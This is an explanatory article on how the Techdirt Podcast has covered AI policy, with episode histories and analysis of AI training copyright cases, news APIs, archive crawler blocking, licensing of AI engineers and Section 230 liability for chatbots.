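# The Techdirt Podcast on artificial intelligence and AI policy

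## What the Techdirt Podcast is and how it has covered AI

The Techdirt Podcast is an American interview show about technology, law and public policy. Its host, Mike Masnick, founded the blog Techdirt in 1997 and edits it. He has written nearly 50,000 posts there, according to *So to Speak*, a podcast from the free-speech group FIRE. He coined the phrase "Streisand effect" for attempts to hide something that end up publicising it. Techdirt also has a think tank, the Copia Institute, which publishes policy reports, designs games about policy and files court briefs. Since 2022 the podcast has often discussed generative AI, the kind of software behind chatbots and image generators. These discussions have mostly been about who may use existing work to build these systems, who should be responsible when they cause harm, and whether they give their users more power or less.

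Masnick has his own positions on those questions and is not a neutral moderator. The Copia Institute filed a brief when the Supreme Court took up Section 230, the main US law on online services' liability, in the 2023 *Gonzalez* case, and another in *Cox v. Sony*, a dispute over an internet provider's liability for its customers' piracy. The podcast ran an episode on each case, and the guests on both included Cathy Gellis, the lawyer who wrote the briefs, according to the episode lists in My Podcast Data's *Techdirt* and Play Podcasts' *Techdirt* show. Some guests disagree with Masnick, and a few episodes were made because of such disagreements. In 2021, for example, the WIRED writer Gilad Edelman came on to defend a cover story about Section 230 that Techdirt had attacked.

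### From three co-hosts to an interview show

The first episode came out on 13 November 2014, with Dennis Yang and Hersh Reddy as co-hosts. Techdirt (2014) announced a "weekly-ish schedule (no promises)" and a format borrowed from the blog, with an essay from Masnick followed by a discussion. Episodes would focus on larger ideas rather than the week's news. The first episode's essay discussed the writer David Brin's argument that surveillance cameras might protect privacy better if everyone could look through them. Reddy was a patent attorney with a computer science degree. Yang, a co-founder of Techdirt, was working on a chatbot startup by the summer of 2016, which gave the show an early reason to talk about chatbots.

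The trio gradually gave way to guests. By the 200th episode, in February 2019, the show was calling its original line-up "increasingly-rare", according to Play Podcasts. Yang and Reddy returned for the 300th, released on 5 October 2021, to talk about how their views had changed since the show began.

Output has slowed since then. The first 300 episodes took a little under seven years, or about 43 a year; the next 153 took nearly five, or about 32 a year. In 2026, Techdirt released episode 451 on 12 May (Techdirt, 2026), episode 452 in June, no episodes in July, and episode 453, an interview with the new head of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, on 11 August (Techdirt, 2026).

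Episode totals differ slightly between directories. Play Podcasts counted 459 items when Techdirt's own numbering had reached 452. The seven extra items are almost certainly the six teasers and one short special from Masnick's other podcast, Ctrl-Alt-Speech, that ran on the same feed in 2024.

### Original interviews and cross-posts

Most episodes are original interviews, for which Masnick's team picks the guest and the subject. The rest are largely cross-posts, which are recordings that another show or event made with Masnick as a guest and that Techdirt later republished. Techdirt has drawn on outside events since its second episode, which it built from an interview Masnick was conducting on stage at a conference that week. Play Podcasts dates the first crossover with another podcast, from the venture capital firm a16z, to November 2015. Of the 46 numbered episodes between January 2025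 and August 2026, ten were cross-posts, and two more came from other podcasts that Masnick hosts.

Masnick mostly asks the questions in original interviews but answers them in cross-posts, so cross-posts may be the better place to hear his opinions, although someone else chose the questions and the other guests. Cross-posts also fill gaps in the schedule, as in May 2023, when Techdirt offered one "to tide you over" while new interviews were in the works. The mix of subjects on the feed therefore depends partly on who happened to invite Masnick that month, which makes it weak evidence of editorial intent.

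Ctrl-Alt-Speech is easy to confuse with the Techdirt Podcast, but it is a separate show. Masnick started it in March 2024 with Ben Whitelaw, who writes the newsletter Everything in Moderation. They bill it as a weekly podcast on the latest news in online speech. It works through a list of stories, whereas the Techdirt Podcast usually spends an hour on one subject. The 5 June 2026 episode, which Techdirt tagged *artificial intelligence*, covered Meta's settings for teenagers' accounts, hackers who used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts, and a legal dispute involving LEGO.

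Two of the 2024 teasers were about AI. One covered Meta's new policy for labelling AI-generated content, and the other covered political deepfakes in the Indian election. According to Play Podcasts, Masnick was not on the first, and Whitelaw discussed the policy with a guest host, Alice Hunsberger.

### Four terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from many examples. Much of what people call AI is not generative. A facial recognition system, for instance, matches a face against a database and produces nothing new.

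Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on example data until the model performs well. With a language model, the training program hides the next word of a passage, has the model guess it, measures how far off the guess was, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next guess more accurate. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Developers have to copy works to train on them, which raises copyright questions. The finished model is a very large set of numbers rather than a folder of files, and nobody can simply delete one book from it. Models can still sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

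Fair use is the US copyright rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use (including whether it gives the original a new purpose), the nature of the copied work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. No single factor is decisive and judges decide case by case, so a company that trains AI on copyrighted books can't be sure beforehand whether its copying is allowed. The podcast had a settled view of fair use long before AI made the rule urgent. A February 2015 episode was titled "Fair Use Protects Culture From Copyright, Not The Other Way Around".

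Section 230 is the 1996 US law under which online services are generally not liable for what others post on them. If someone posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but usually not the forum. The law does not cover intellectual property claims, so the copyright fights over AI mostly fall outside it. It protects services only for words that came from somebody else, so it does not clearly apply to a chatbot that composes its own sentences.

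### The AI episodes

The show discussed AI well before generative AI arrived. It ran episodes on self-driving cars in 2015 and 2017. Episode 82, in July 2016, was about whether chatbots were a fad, with Veronica Belmont as guest. Three weeks later, according to the dates in Play Podcasts, the hosts asked why some algorithms appear to be racist. In October 2018, David Kaye, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression, came on to talk about AI and human rights.

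The podcast first covered generative AI in September 2022, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table begins slightly earlier, with an interview about deleting data from trained models, and ends in May 2026. The moon.fm directory ends with the August 2026 episode, which is not about AI, so the table omits any episodes from that autumn.

| Date | Guest | Format | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
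| 12 Apr 2022 | Tiffany Li, law professor | Original | What happens to a trained model when its data has to go? |
| 13 Sep 2022 | Rob Sheridan, artist and designer | Original | Does AI art threaten artists? |
| 21 Feb 2023 | Kathryn Tewson, who investigated DoNotPay | Original | What was behind a supposed "AI lawyer"? |
| 24 Oct 2023 | Kashmir Hill, journalist | Original | What has Clearview AI's facial recognition done to privacy? |
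| 28 Nov 2023 | Jonathan Ross, head of the AI hardware company Groq | Original | What will much faster AI change? |
| 13 Dec 2023 | Chinmayi Sharma, professor | Original | Should AI engineers need a licence? |
| 14 May 2024 | Eric Goldman, law professor | Original | Will regulation kill generative AI? |
| 14 Aug 2024 | Nathan Baschez, founder of the word processor Lex | Original | Can AI help writers without replacing them? |
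| 14 Jan 2025 | Alex Winter and Tim Hwang | Cross-post (The Dynamist) | How should copyright treat AI? |
| 19 Aug 2025 | Chris Riley, Data Transfer Initiative | Original | Should people be able to move their personal AI data? |
| 7 Oct 2025 | Gabriel Weinberg, head of DuckDuckGo | Original | Can a smaller firm give users more control over AI? |
| 5 Dec 2025 | Alex Komoroske | Original | What is "resonant computing"? |
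| 16 Dec 2025 | Jeff Jarvis, professor | Original | Could publishers serve news to AI through an API? |
| 21 Jan 2026 | Alex Komoroske and Zoe Weinberg | Cross-post (Galaxy Brain) | How would resonant computing work? |
| 3 Feb 2026 | Konstantinos Komaitis, internet policy expert | Original | Does AI remove or provide user agency? |
| 17 Mar 2026 | Karl Bode, Techdirt writer | Original | What is AI's place in society? |
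| 24 Mar 2026 | Jess Miers, Matt Perault and Matt Reeder | Cross-post (Cato Institute panel) | How does Section 230 apply to AI? |
| 12 May 2026 | Dave Hansen, Mark Graham and Kendra Albert | Cross-post (Future Knowledge) | How can the web's record survive AI? |

A few of these are borderline. Clearview's product is AI but not generative AI. The descriptions of the two resonant-computing episodes never use the word "AI", but the episodes belong here because they are relevant to user control.

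Half of the eighteen episodes fall between August 2025 and May 2026, so AI has taken up a growing share of the schedule even as the podcast has released fewer episodes. In 2023 and 2024, Masnick invited Sharma and Goldman to talk about regulation. Of the six original interviews since August 2025, four deal with user control and, judging by the descriptions, none is mainly about regulation. Legal topics in that later period come up mainly in cross-posted episodes. The only episode directly about copyright and AI was the second part of a four-part series from the Foundation for American Innovation, hosted by Evan Swarztrauber, and the Section 230 panel was a Cato Institute event with its own moderator. Three of the original guests (Ross, Baschez and Weinberg) headed companies with an AI product, so they had a commercial interest in predicting that such products would do well.

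### What the record consists of

Nearly everything people have said on the show exists only as audio. Each episode normally comes with a written description of a few sentences, and public transcripts are scarce. However, ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Techdirt* lists a transcription as available for the 29 January 2026 episode of the sister show, Ctrl-Alt-Speech, where Masnick and Komaitis first touched on the disagreement about AI that they then took to the Techdirt Podcast. The other written sources are the guests' own papers and articles, and Masnick's posts.

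The episode descriptions are reliable for dates, names and topics, but much less reliable for opinions, because they carry the production side's framing (Leigh Beadon, a producer, posts the episodes). The blurb for the Sheridan interview calls much of the controversy over AI art "misguided or overblown". Sheridan or Masnick may have argued that, or it may only be how Beadon chose to introduce the episode. Techdirt introduced the Bode episode as proof that Masnick and Bode "actually agree on most things". That may well be right, but it is the show's own account, and its commenters thought the two were arguing.

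A guest's paper is firmer evidence, but only of the guest's view. Goldman's "Generative AI Is Doomed" doesn't show how Masnick responded to its argument on the podcast. Episode descriptions occasionally record his doubts. In one from January 2024, Masnick "isn't entirely convinced" by a proposed design code for social media. Most descriptions don't mention disagreement, but that isn't good evidence that he agreed. An eighty-word summary also doesn't show what a speaker conceded under questioning, or how much of the hour went to the topic in the title.

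The blog is the best written source for Masnick's own opinions. In a post of 9 June 2026, under Techdirt's *llms* tag, Masnick called AI tools "powerful and important", said they had many problems, and criticized chief executives who order their staff to use them. The post makes Masnick's position in June 2026 clear, but it is poor evidence of what Masnick told Sheridan in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

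## Copyright: who may use existing work to build AI

The podcast's copyright episodes bear on three questions that people often conflate: whether training a model on a work infringes its copyright, whether the model's output infringes it, and whether creators can lose income even when neither infringes.

Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson explains in the podcast interview *AI Copyright Lawsuits with Pam Samuelson* (Rozenshtein and Samuelson, 2025) that developers copy a work into a dataset and again during training, and that each copy infringes unless it is fair use. An output infringes only if its expression is substantially similar to the original's, because copyright does not cover facts or ideas. A chatbot can give advice drawn from every mushroom book in print without infringing any of them, as long as its wording is new, though that advice may reduce the books' sales.

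*Is AI Art The End For Artists?* (episode 329, September 2022) was about income rather than infringement, and Techdirt filed it under "short answer: no". The guest, the artist Rob Sheridan, had taken up AI art tools himself, but the episode description doesn't give his reasons. "No" is fairly easy to defend, because image generators could take most of the quick, cheap commissions that some illustrators live on without ending art as a profession. Sheridan's experience is good evidence that an artist can work with AI, but not of what happens to an illustrator whose clients use AI instead of hiring anyone.

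### The case against using copyright

Masnick took up the legal side in episode 408 (January 2025), which Techdirt cross-posted as *Copyright vs AI*. The other guests were Alex Winter, the actor and filmmaker, and Tim Hwang, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank behind the original show. According to The Dynamist's *Copyright Versus AI Part 2* (2025), the guests doubted that restricting AI development through copyright law was "either practical or beneficial". The description only names their themes. Put together as an argument, they come to something like this:

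1. Training is fair use, because a model learns from works and does not republish them.
2. AI companies therefore owe nothing for training, and their licensing deals with media outlets are a "shakedown".
3. Creative industries can't stop a new technology and do better to adapt, as Napster showed.
4. Workers do need protection and fair pay, but copyright is a poor way to provide them.

The first premise is not in the description, but the second depends on it. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor and later a guest on the podcast, has argued for it. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *AI companies' media deals are "pure lobbying," argues journalism professor Jeff Jarvis*, he said that journalists "have always learned from others' work" and that nobody can copyright facts.

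Creators' lawyers reply that a court shouldn't look at training on its own. As Samuelson describes their argument, a model trained on a book produces something that satisfies demand for the book, so the model is a means of making substitutes. She doubts that this argument works when the output shares only information with the book. Scale also complicates the comparison with learning. The journalist Alex Reisner has built a searchable database of nearly 140,000 film and television scripts that AI developers used without permission, according to The Bulwark's *The Copyrighted Material Being Used to Train AI*. No screenwriting student reads that many scripts and then writes for millions of customers at once. Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2024) records that a witness for the publishers' side at a January 2024 hearing said developers' use of copyrighted work often went beyond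 fair use and asked for licensing.

The word "shakedown" suggests that media outlets are extorting money. Jarvis dislikes the deals too, but he blames the buyers. He said AI companies were buying publishers' silence on lawsuits and legislation, and that most local and independent outlets would get nothing. Either description may fit some deals. But a company that pays to avoid a lawsuit hasn't shown that the lawsuit was baseless, and in January 2025 no US court had yet decided whether training a generative model was fair use. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, also thinks the AI companies hold the power, and in *Why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms* he describes them as already among the richest and most powerful in history. It is hard to see how a local newspaper could extort money from one of them.

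Napster, which let people swap music files for free from 1999, is an awkward precedent for both sides of the AI copyright dispute. Record companies beat Napster in court but couldn't make listeners go back to CDs, and much of their money now comes from streaming services that license their music. According to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, David Buttle, a consultant who works with a coalition of publishers, wants news organisations to learn from the music industry and get better at securing their intellectual property.

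A better practical objection is the number of authors. Samuelson said Anthropic's economic expert had argued that the cost of making deals with millions of them would make any licensing scheme unworkable. The Copyright Clearance Center wants to sell a collective licence for training in the US but doesn't hold the rights it would need. France and Germany have collecting societies that can license work by a large share of the authors in a field at once. One European scholar she mentioned would let everyone train without a licence and have AI companies pay into a fund for authors. The number of authors is therefore a good argument against requiring each author's permission, but a much weaker one against paying them.

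Winter came to the discussion from Hollywood's recent labour negotiations, and the concern for workers deserves more than the half-sentence the description gives it. A screenwriter may lose work to AI even if no one infringes the copyright in a script. The studio usually owns that copyright, so it could license the script for training and keep the money. A union contract can deal with that in ways copyright mostly can't. But many novelists and freelance illustrators have no union contract, and their copyrights may be their only leverage.

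### Bought books and pirated books

Suppose two companies train the same model on the same 500,000 books. One buys a used copy of each and scans it, while the other downloads them all from a pirate site. The companies differ only in how they first copied the books. Their models are identical, so they produce the same outputs and reduce authors' sales by the same amount.

Anthropic did both. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was "highly transformative" and a fair use, and that Anthropic could also buy print books, scan them and throw away the paper. He ruled against the company over the copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries. As a trial over those copies approached, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Alsup was unhappy with the first draft of the settlement, but the settlement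 won final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

Buying the same books would have cost $10 million, assuming $20 a copy. Jarvis points out in *APIs for news* that authors would then have earned the royalty on one copy each, and that they earned nothing from the used books Anthropic did buy. The ruling made piracy very expensive, but it gave authors no continuing income from training. Some of the settlement money also goes to publishers, because they own many of the copyrights.

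Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* within days of Alsup's ruling. Meta had also trained on pirated books, but Chhabria, unlike Alsup, didn't think the piracy settled anything. The authors claimed lost sales and lost licence fees. He found that Meta's guardrails kept its model from reproducing their books, and he agreed with Alsup that authors have no right to control a market for training licences. He was more interested in market dilution, the idea that a flood of AI-written books could ruin the market for human-written ones without copying their wording. But the plaintiffs had produced no evidence of it, so Meta won. Under his approach, the two companies in the example would be treated the same, and both might lose to authors who brought good sales data. Samuelson finds it hard to see why authors who can't control the licensing market should be able to object to dilution, and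 she wants evidence that it happens.

The Third Circuit's decision of 29 September 2026 was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. A contractor for ROSS used thousands of headnotes to write memos, each containing a question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled by how well they answered it. ROSS trained its system on about 25,000 of these memos. The search engine showed users only passages from the judgments, which anyone may copy.

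ROSS lost over its training even though its outputs contained none of Westlaw's text. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. In April 2026, the same court had ruled in favor of UpCodes, a website that republished technical standards word for word once building codes had incorporated them. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes that result to the standards body's failure to prove that it had lost its market.

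Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's reasoning on merger, the rule that copyright doesn't cover wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California, and ROSS's product was not generative. Still, the ruling suggests that buying books might not be enough to make training on them legal. If a company trained on textbooks it had bought and sold the result as a replacement for them, the publishers would cite ROSS.

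The courts have accepted a good part of the case against using copyright to restrict AI training. Both California judges treated training a generative model as transformative and said that authors can't insist on a training licence, which supports the "shakedown" complaint as far as training goes. But the courts have not accepted that anything done to train a model is fair. Alsup objected to piracy, and the Third Circuit objected to copying a direct competitor. ROSS's argument that Thomson Reuters was trying to squelch new technology also did badly there. A copyright court can't decide whether union contracts protect workers better than copyright does.

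### An API for news

Chatbots need current articles to answer questions about the news, because their past training doesn't include them. This gives news publishers something to sell that novelists don't have. A chatbot that looks up an article may also quote it, which raises copyright questions about outputs as well as training. The Decoder reported that Jarvis thinks training is fair use but direct quotation could be a different matter.

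He came on episode 440, in December 2025, to discuss serving news to AI companies through an API. Techdirt's description, *Could News Publishers Embrace AI Via An API?*, gives no detail, but Jarvis also wrote the idea up for Nieman Lab's predictions for 2026. He argues that journalists have a duty to be where people look for information, and cites a study in which reputable sites blocked 15.5 AI crawlers on average and misinformation sites fewer than one. Twipe's *A Curated List* (2025) quotes the proposal itself, which is brief: publishers create "keys" to their news and use them to open talks with AI companies. With the usual workings of an API filled in, it would go roughly like this:

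1. Publishers, alone or as a group, put their articles into a form that software can read easily and set up a channel for requests.
2. An AI company asks for a key, a code that identifies it. The two sides negotiate how the company may use the articles, how it will credit and link to them, and possibly what it will pay.
3. When someone asks a chatbot about the news, the AI company's system sends a request with its key and receives the relevant articles.
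4. The chatbot's answer includes the publisher's name and a link. The publisher can see what the company requested and can cancel the key if the company breaks the terms.

Publishers would pay to build this. Jarvis mentions only "possibly payment" by AI companies, but there are other ways to fund it. Politico is testing a connection that lets paying subscribers to its energy service use its reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot (Editor and Publisher, *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*). *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a system closer to Jarvis's, which sends AI agents clean text and bylines instead of full web pages. The basic idea is older than chatbots. The Guardian, the New York Times and NPR all opened APIs to outside developers in 2008 (Weinberger, *The Rise, Fall, and Possible Rise of Open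 News Platforms*).

Publishers are in a weak position to negotiate with AI companies. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI agents are coming for news* notes that Wikipedia had a paid API for years and AI companies scraped the site anyway. A company has little reason to accept terms for articles it can take from an open web page. Publishers could change that by blocking crawlers, but Jarvis wants them to stop blocking. He also says AI no longer needs news for training, and if he is right, publishers have only fresh reporting to bargain with. Pachal (2026) found a market forming in which the buyers set the price, as reported in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*.

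Publishers might benefit from selling together. Madhav Chinnappa, a former visiting fellow at the Reuters Institute, has proposed that publishers in each country jointly offer something AI companies would want to pay for, an idea he calls "NATO for News" in WAN-IFRA's *We don't want to sleepwalk into this* (2026). Individual deals sometimes include smaller outlets too. Apple's recent agreements with more than 20 news organisations include local ones, though Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* had no financial terms to report.

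Jarvis's API differs from a link tax, though the two are easy to confuse. A link tax is a law that makes large platforms pay publishers for linking to their news or quoting it. Jarvis (2024) opposed one such bill in *The California Journalism Preservation Act*, a paper hosted on a California Chamber of Commerce site. Under the bill, platforms would have had to pay for links and go to arbitration, and the money would have been divided according to how often each publisher's links appeared. Joining the API would be voluntary. Any payment would be for access to articles, and links would be part of what publishers got in return.

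Jarvis argues that links are valuable to publishers, citing disputes in Germany, Spain and Canada. When the German publisher Axel Springer refused Google a free licence, its visits from Google Search fell by 40%, and it gave in after two weeks. After Google News left Spain over a compulsory fee, daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by between 8.4% and 14.6%. Meta dropped news in Canada. But Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million, which is more than a voluntary API can guarantee. The argument also depends on people following the links, which they may not do after reading a chatbot's summary. Jarvis himself says that whether users click is "another question".

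### How blocking AI crawlers can shut out archives

Many publishers have chosen to block crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to fetch web pages automatically. That has caused trouble for the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which also uses crawlers and has saved copies of public web pages for close to 30 years. Episode 451 (May 2026) was a cross-posted panel on the problem, and the transcript of Future Knowledge's *Preserving the Web in the Age of AI* contains Masnick's views in his own words.

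Some sites shut archives out without meaning to. The lawyer Kendra Albert described owners of small sites who block all crawlers because their bandwidth costs have shot up and they can't tell one crawler from another. Masnick added that some owners just dislike AI and use whatever block is available. The New York Times and Reddit have blocked the Wayback Machine specifically. Masnick thinks the Times is protecting its negotiations with AI companies, which would have less reason to buy old articles if they could get them from an archive.

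He called that fear "overblown and misguided". Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, said that the reporter Andrew Deck had found no publisher with evidence of AI companies exploiting the archive's copies. Graham has an obvious interest, and publishers would struggle to detect such copying, but he also listed safeguards. The archive limits how fast anyone can request pages, generally keeps its underlying files closed to the public, and at the Times's request switched off a feature that lists large numbers of a site's addresses. Still, the publishers' worry has some basis. Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance recalled a library negotiating with a large newspaper that charged six figures for a licence to its data.

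Pages that nobody archives may disappear. Graham cited a Pew study in which 38% of a collection of ten-year-old web addresses no longer worked. The Wayback Machine holds nearly half a million MTV News articles and the work of Hong Kong's Apple Daily, which closed under political pressure. Masnick also worried, much as Jarvis did, that if careful publications block every AI tool, the tools will rely more on worse publications.

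The law makes it hard to treat archives differently from AI companies. Judges in fair use cases can consider why someone copied a page, and courts have accepted Google's cached copies of whole websites. But lawsuits over scraping often rely on other rules, such as the federal anti-hacking statute and the ban on circumventing technical locks, and Albert said that motive matters much less under those rules. Reddit, for example, is suing a company that scraped Reddit posts from Google's search results, even though any copyright in the posts mostly belongs to users. If Reddit wins, the precedent could also be used against researchers and librarians.

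A publisher can avoid much of the damage by using its robots.txt file, which gives crawlers instructions, to exclude specific crawlers while allowing the Internet Archive's. However, an AI company could ignore the file, and the site owner has to know which crawler is which. Some publishers have gone further, and more than 300 local newsrooms in the United States now use a free Internet Archive service to preserve their work.

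## Regulation: who should answer for the harm AI does

Besides copyright, the podcast has covered the harm that finished AI products do to people, for instance by exposing their data or giving them bad advice. Guests have discussed four responses. Regulators can make a company destroy a model built on data it had no right to, and they can use ordinary consumer law against false claims about what an AI product does. Congress could require AI engineers to hold licences, as doctors do. Courts could hold AI companies liable for what their chatbots write, though this depends partly on Section 230.

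### Destroying models and policing claims

Law professor Tiffany Li discussed a paper called "Algorithmic Destruction" on the podcast in April 2022. Privacy laws in Europe and some US states let people require a company to delete their data. But deleting the data doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Li calls this effect an "algorithmic shadow". In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures. The episode description in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Techdirt* suggests that Li thought policymakers were ignoring what deletion means for trained models.

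Destroying the model stops a company from continuing to benefit from data it took wrongly, without anyone having to work out what each person's photo was worth. But it is a harsh penalty for a startup with only one model, and customers uninvolved in the dispute lose the product. Regulators would probably hesitate to order it for a very expensive model. Anthropic paid to settle with book authors and kept its models. The remedy also doesn't help someone who gets bad advice from a lawfully trained chatbot.

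Kathryn Tewson's February 2023 episode was about false claims. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a "robot lawyer", and Tewson had investigated the company and written about it for Techdirt. Nineteen months later, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The FTC didn't need a new AI law, because deceptive advertising was already illegal. But this approach depends on what a company has promised, so it is much harder to use against a chatbot company that tells people not to rely on its product for legal advice, even if they rely on it anyway.

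### Licensing AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, wants individual engineers to be responsible for the harm AI does. She discussed her article with Masnick in December 2023 on the Techdirt episode *Could Engineer Licensing Make AI Safer?*, which introduced it as "brand new". The final version, Sharma (2025), may differ in places from the draft they discussed. In it, she thanks Masnick for his insight into the industry.

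She argues that companies make money by releasing products quickly, and customers can't tell good AI from bad. Governments update rules slowly and can't match the industry's salaries. Plaintiffs struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. She therefore holds the engineers responsible, because they make the important decisions and understand them. As an example of bad engineering, she cites a review that found none of 62 AI models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course fit for clinical use.

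Her scheme has six parts:

1. Accredited universities teach a common curriculum, including safety, security and ethics, which few AI degrees require now.
2. Anyone who builds commercial AI products needs a licence from a federal board. The board, which includes members of the public, decides what counts as AI engineering and may create different tiers of licence.
3. The board and professional associations write technical and ethical standards for each field and keep them up to date. Sharma's model is the psychiatric diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years.
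4. The engineer who gives final approval is responsible for the whole product, from its training data to its safety testing. This comes from the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The civil engineers' society held the engineer whose seal approved the design responsible for all of it.
5. Colleagues and the public can report an engineer to a tribunal, which can impose fines, require more training, or suspend or revoke a licence.
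6. People harmed by the product can sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had no contract with the engineer. The court asks whether the work met the customary standards of the profession, as other experts describe them.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. It wrongly says yes, and the person ends up in hospital. If a large company built the chatbot, the patient could complain to the tribunal, which would review the conduct of the engineer who approved it. If the standards required tests on drug interactions and the team had skipped them, the engineer could lose their licence. The patient could also sue, and the company's insurance would probably pay. But if the engineer had followed accepted practice, the patient would probably lose, however serious the injury.

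Now suppose volunteers built the chatbot and gave it away. Sharma exempts research labs and open-source communities from licensing, arguing that they aren't building systems for the public. That is true of people who share experimental code, but not of volunteers who run a free chatbot that anyone can use. The licence covers only commercial products, so this patient would have neither a tribunal nor a malpractice claim. If a startup put the volunteers' model into a paid health app, the startup's engineers would need licences and have to answer for a model they hadn't trained. Sharma does suggest, however, that the profession could forbid its members to release highly capable open models.

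Bryan Choi, another law professor, doubts that AI engineers agree on enough practices for a court to apply. Sharma answers that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that licensing would push engineers to agree on standards. I worry more about which standards they would agree on. If every large company rushes its testing, rushed testing becomes customary, and the malpractice rule protects the engineers who do it. The scheme therefore needs a board that writes strict standards and enforces them. Sharma concedes that state medical boards are short of money and too tolerant of poor care, so she wants a well-funded board, possibly with the FTC enforcing the standards.

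Licensing can also become a way to keep competitors out. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma would give half the board's seats to people who don't practise AI engineering. She also thinks licensing people is better for competition than licensing companies or models, because engineers can take their licences with them to a startup.

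David Evan Harris, a policy adviser whom she thanks in the article, mentioned her idea at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. An opinion piece summarised in CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* focuses on the advice instead of the engineer, and considers whether AI systems that give people individual medical or legal guidance should face accountability rules comparable to those for licensed professionals. Such rules could also cover the volunteers' chatbot.

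### Section 230 and what a chatbot writes

Episode 447 (March 2026) was a recording of a panel held in February at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The panel covered AI and decentralized protocols, according to Techdirt's *The Future Of Section 230*. Masnick's fellow panelists were Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron; Matt Reeder, head of legal at the social network Bluesky; and Matt Perault. Cato's *Section 230 at 30* lists Perault as head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.

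*Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (Perault, 2023) explains the test judges use. A defendant is immune under Section 230 only if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of the material, and someone else provided that material.

The company behind the drug-interaction chatbot would pass the first part. The second is arguable, because the patient could claim that the company designed a defective product rather than published a false statement. Perault expects most chatbots to fail the third. Under Section 230, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating material counts as its provider, and the chatbot composed the answer. If it had only highlighted a passage from a hospital's website, the company might be immune.

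Section 230 has no separate rule for unpaid projects, so volunteers who ran their own chatbot would probably fail the test as well. To win, the patient would still have to prove that the volunteers were careless and that the chatbot's answer caused the injury. But volunteers, unlike a large company, probably couldn't pay lawyers to argue about that for years.

Miers and Masnick used to disagree with Perault. Miers argued for immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), and Masnick found the argument convincing. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, a 2023 Techdirt post about two senators' plan to deny AI companies immunity, he pointed out that courts had already protected the snippets Google generates from other people's web pages in response to a search. He didn't see where anyone could draw the line between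 a snippet and a chatbot's answer. One reader replied in the comments that a snippet rewords a particular page that Google links to, while a chatbot may not be drawing on any particular page. That distinction works for invented answers, but less well for chatbots that search the web and cite what they find.

Masnick also argued that the law could hold people responsible for what they prompt a chatbot to write and then publish. This makes sense for libel, but it doesn't help the patient, who asked an honest question and didn't publish anything.

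Miers has since moved closer to Perault. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), she says that AI companies are "at least partial 'creators'" of what their chatbots write, which puts them outside Section 230. She also said at the Cato event that building a chatbot involves "a lot of human, intentional decisions", according to Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026). Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, don't think it covers generative AI either.

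However, neither Miers nor Perault wants AI companies to be liable for everything. Miers would like a new immunity designed for generative AI, and finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. She also warned at Cato that excluding all AI from Section 230 could affect ordinary ranking and sorting of other people's posts. Perault suggested a narrow immunity that would expire after two years, during which researchers would collect evidence of harm. Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney* opposes any immunity, existing or new, because the public would bear the harms of a barely tested technology while tech companies took the benefits.

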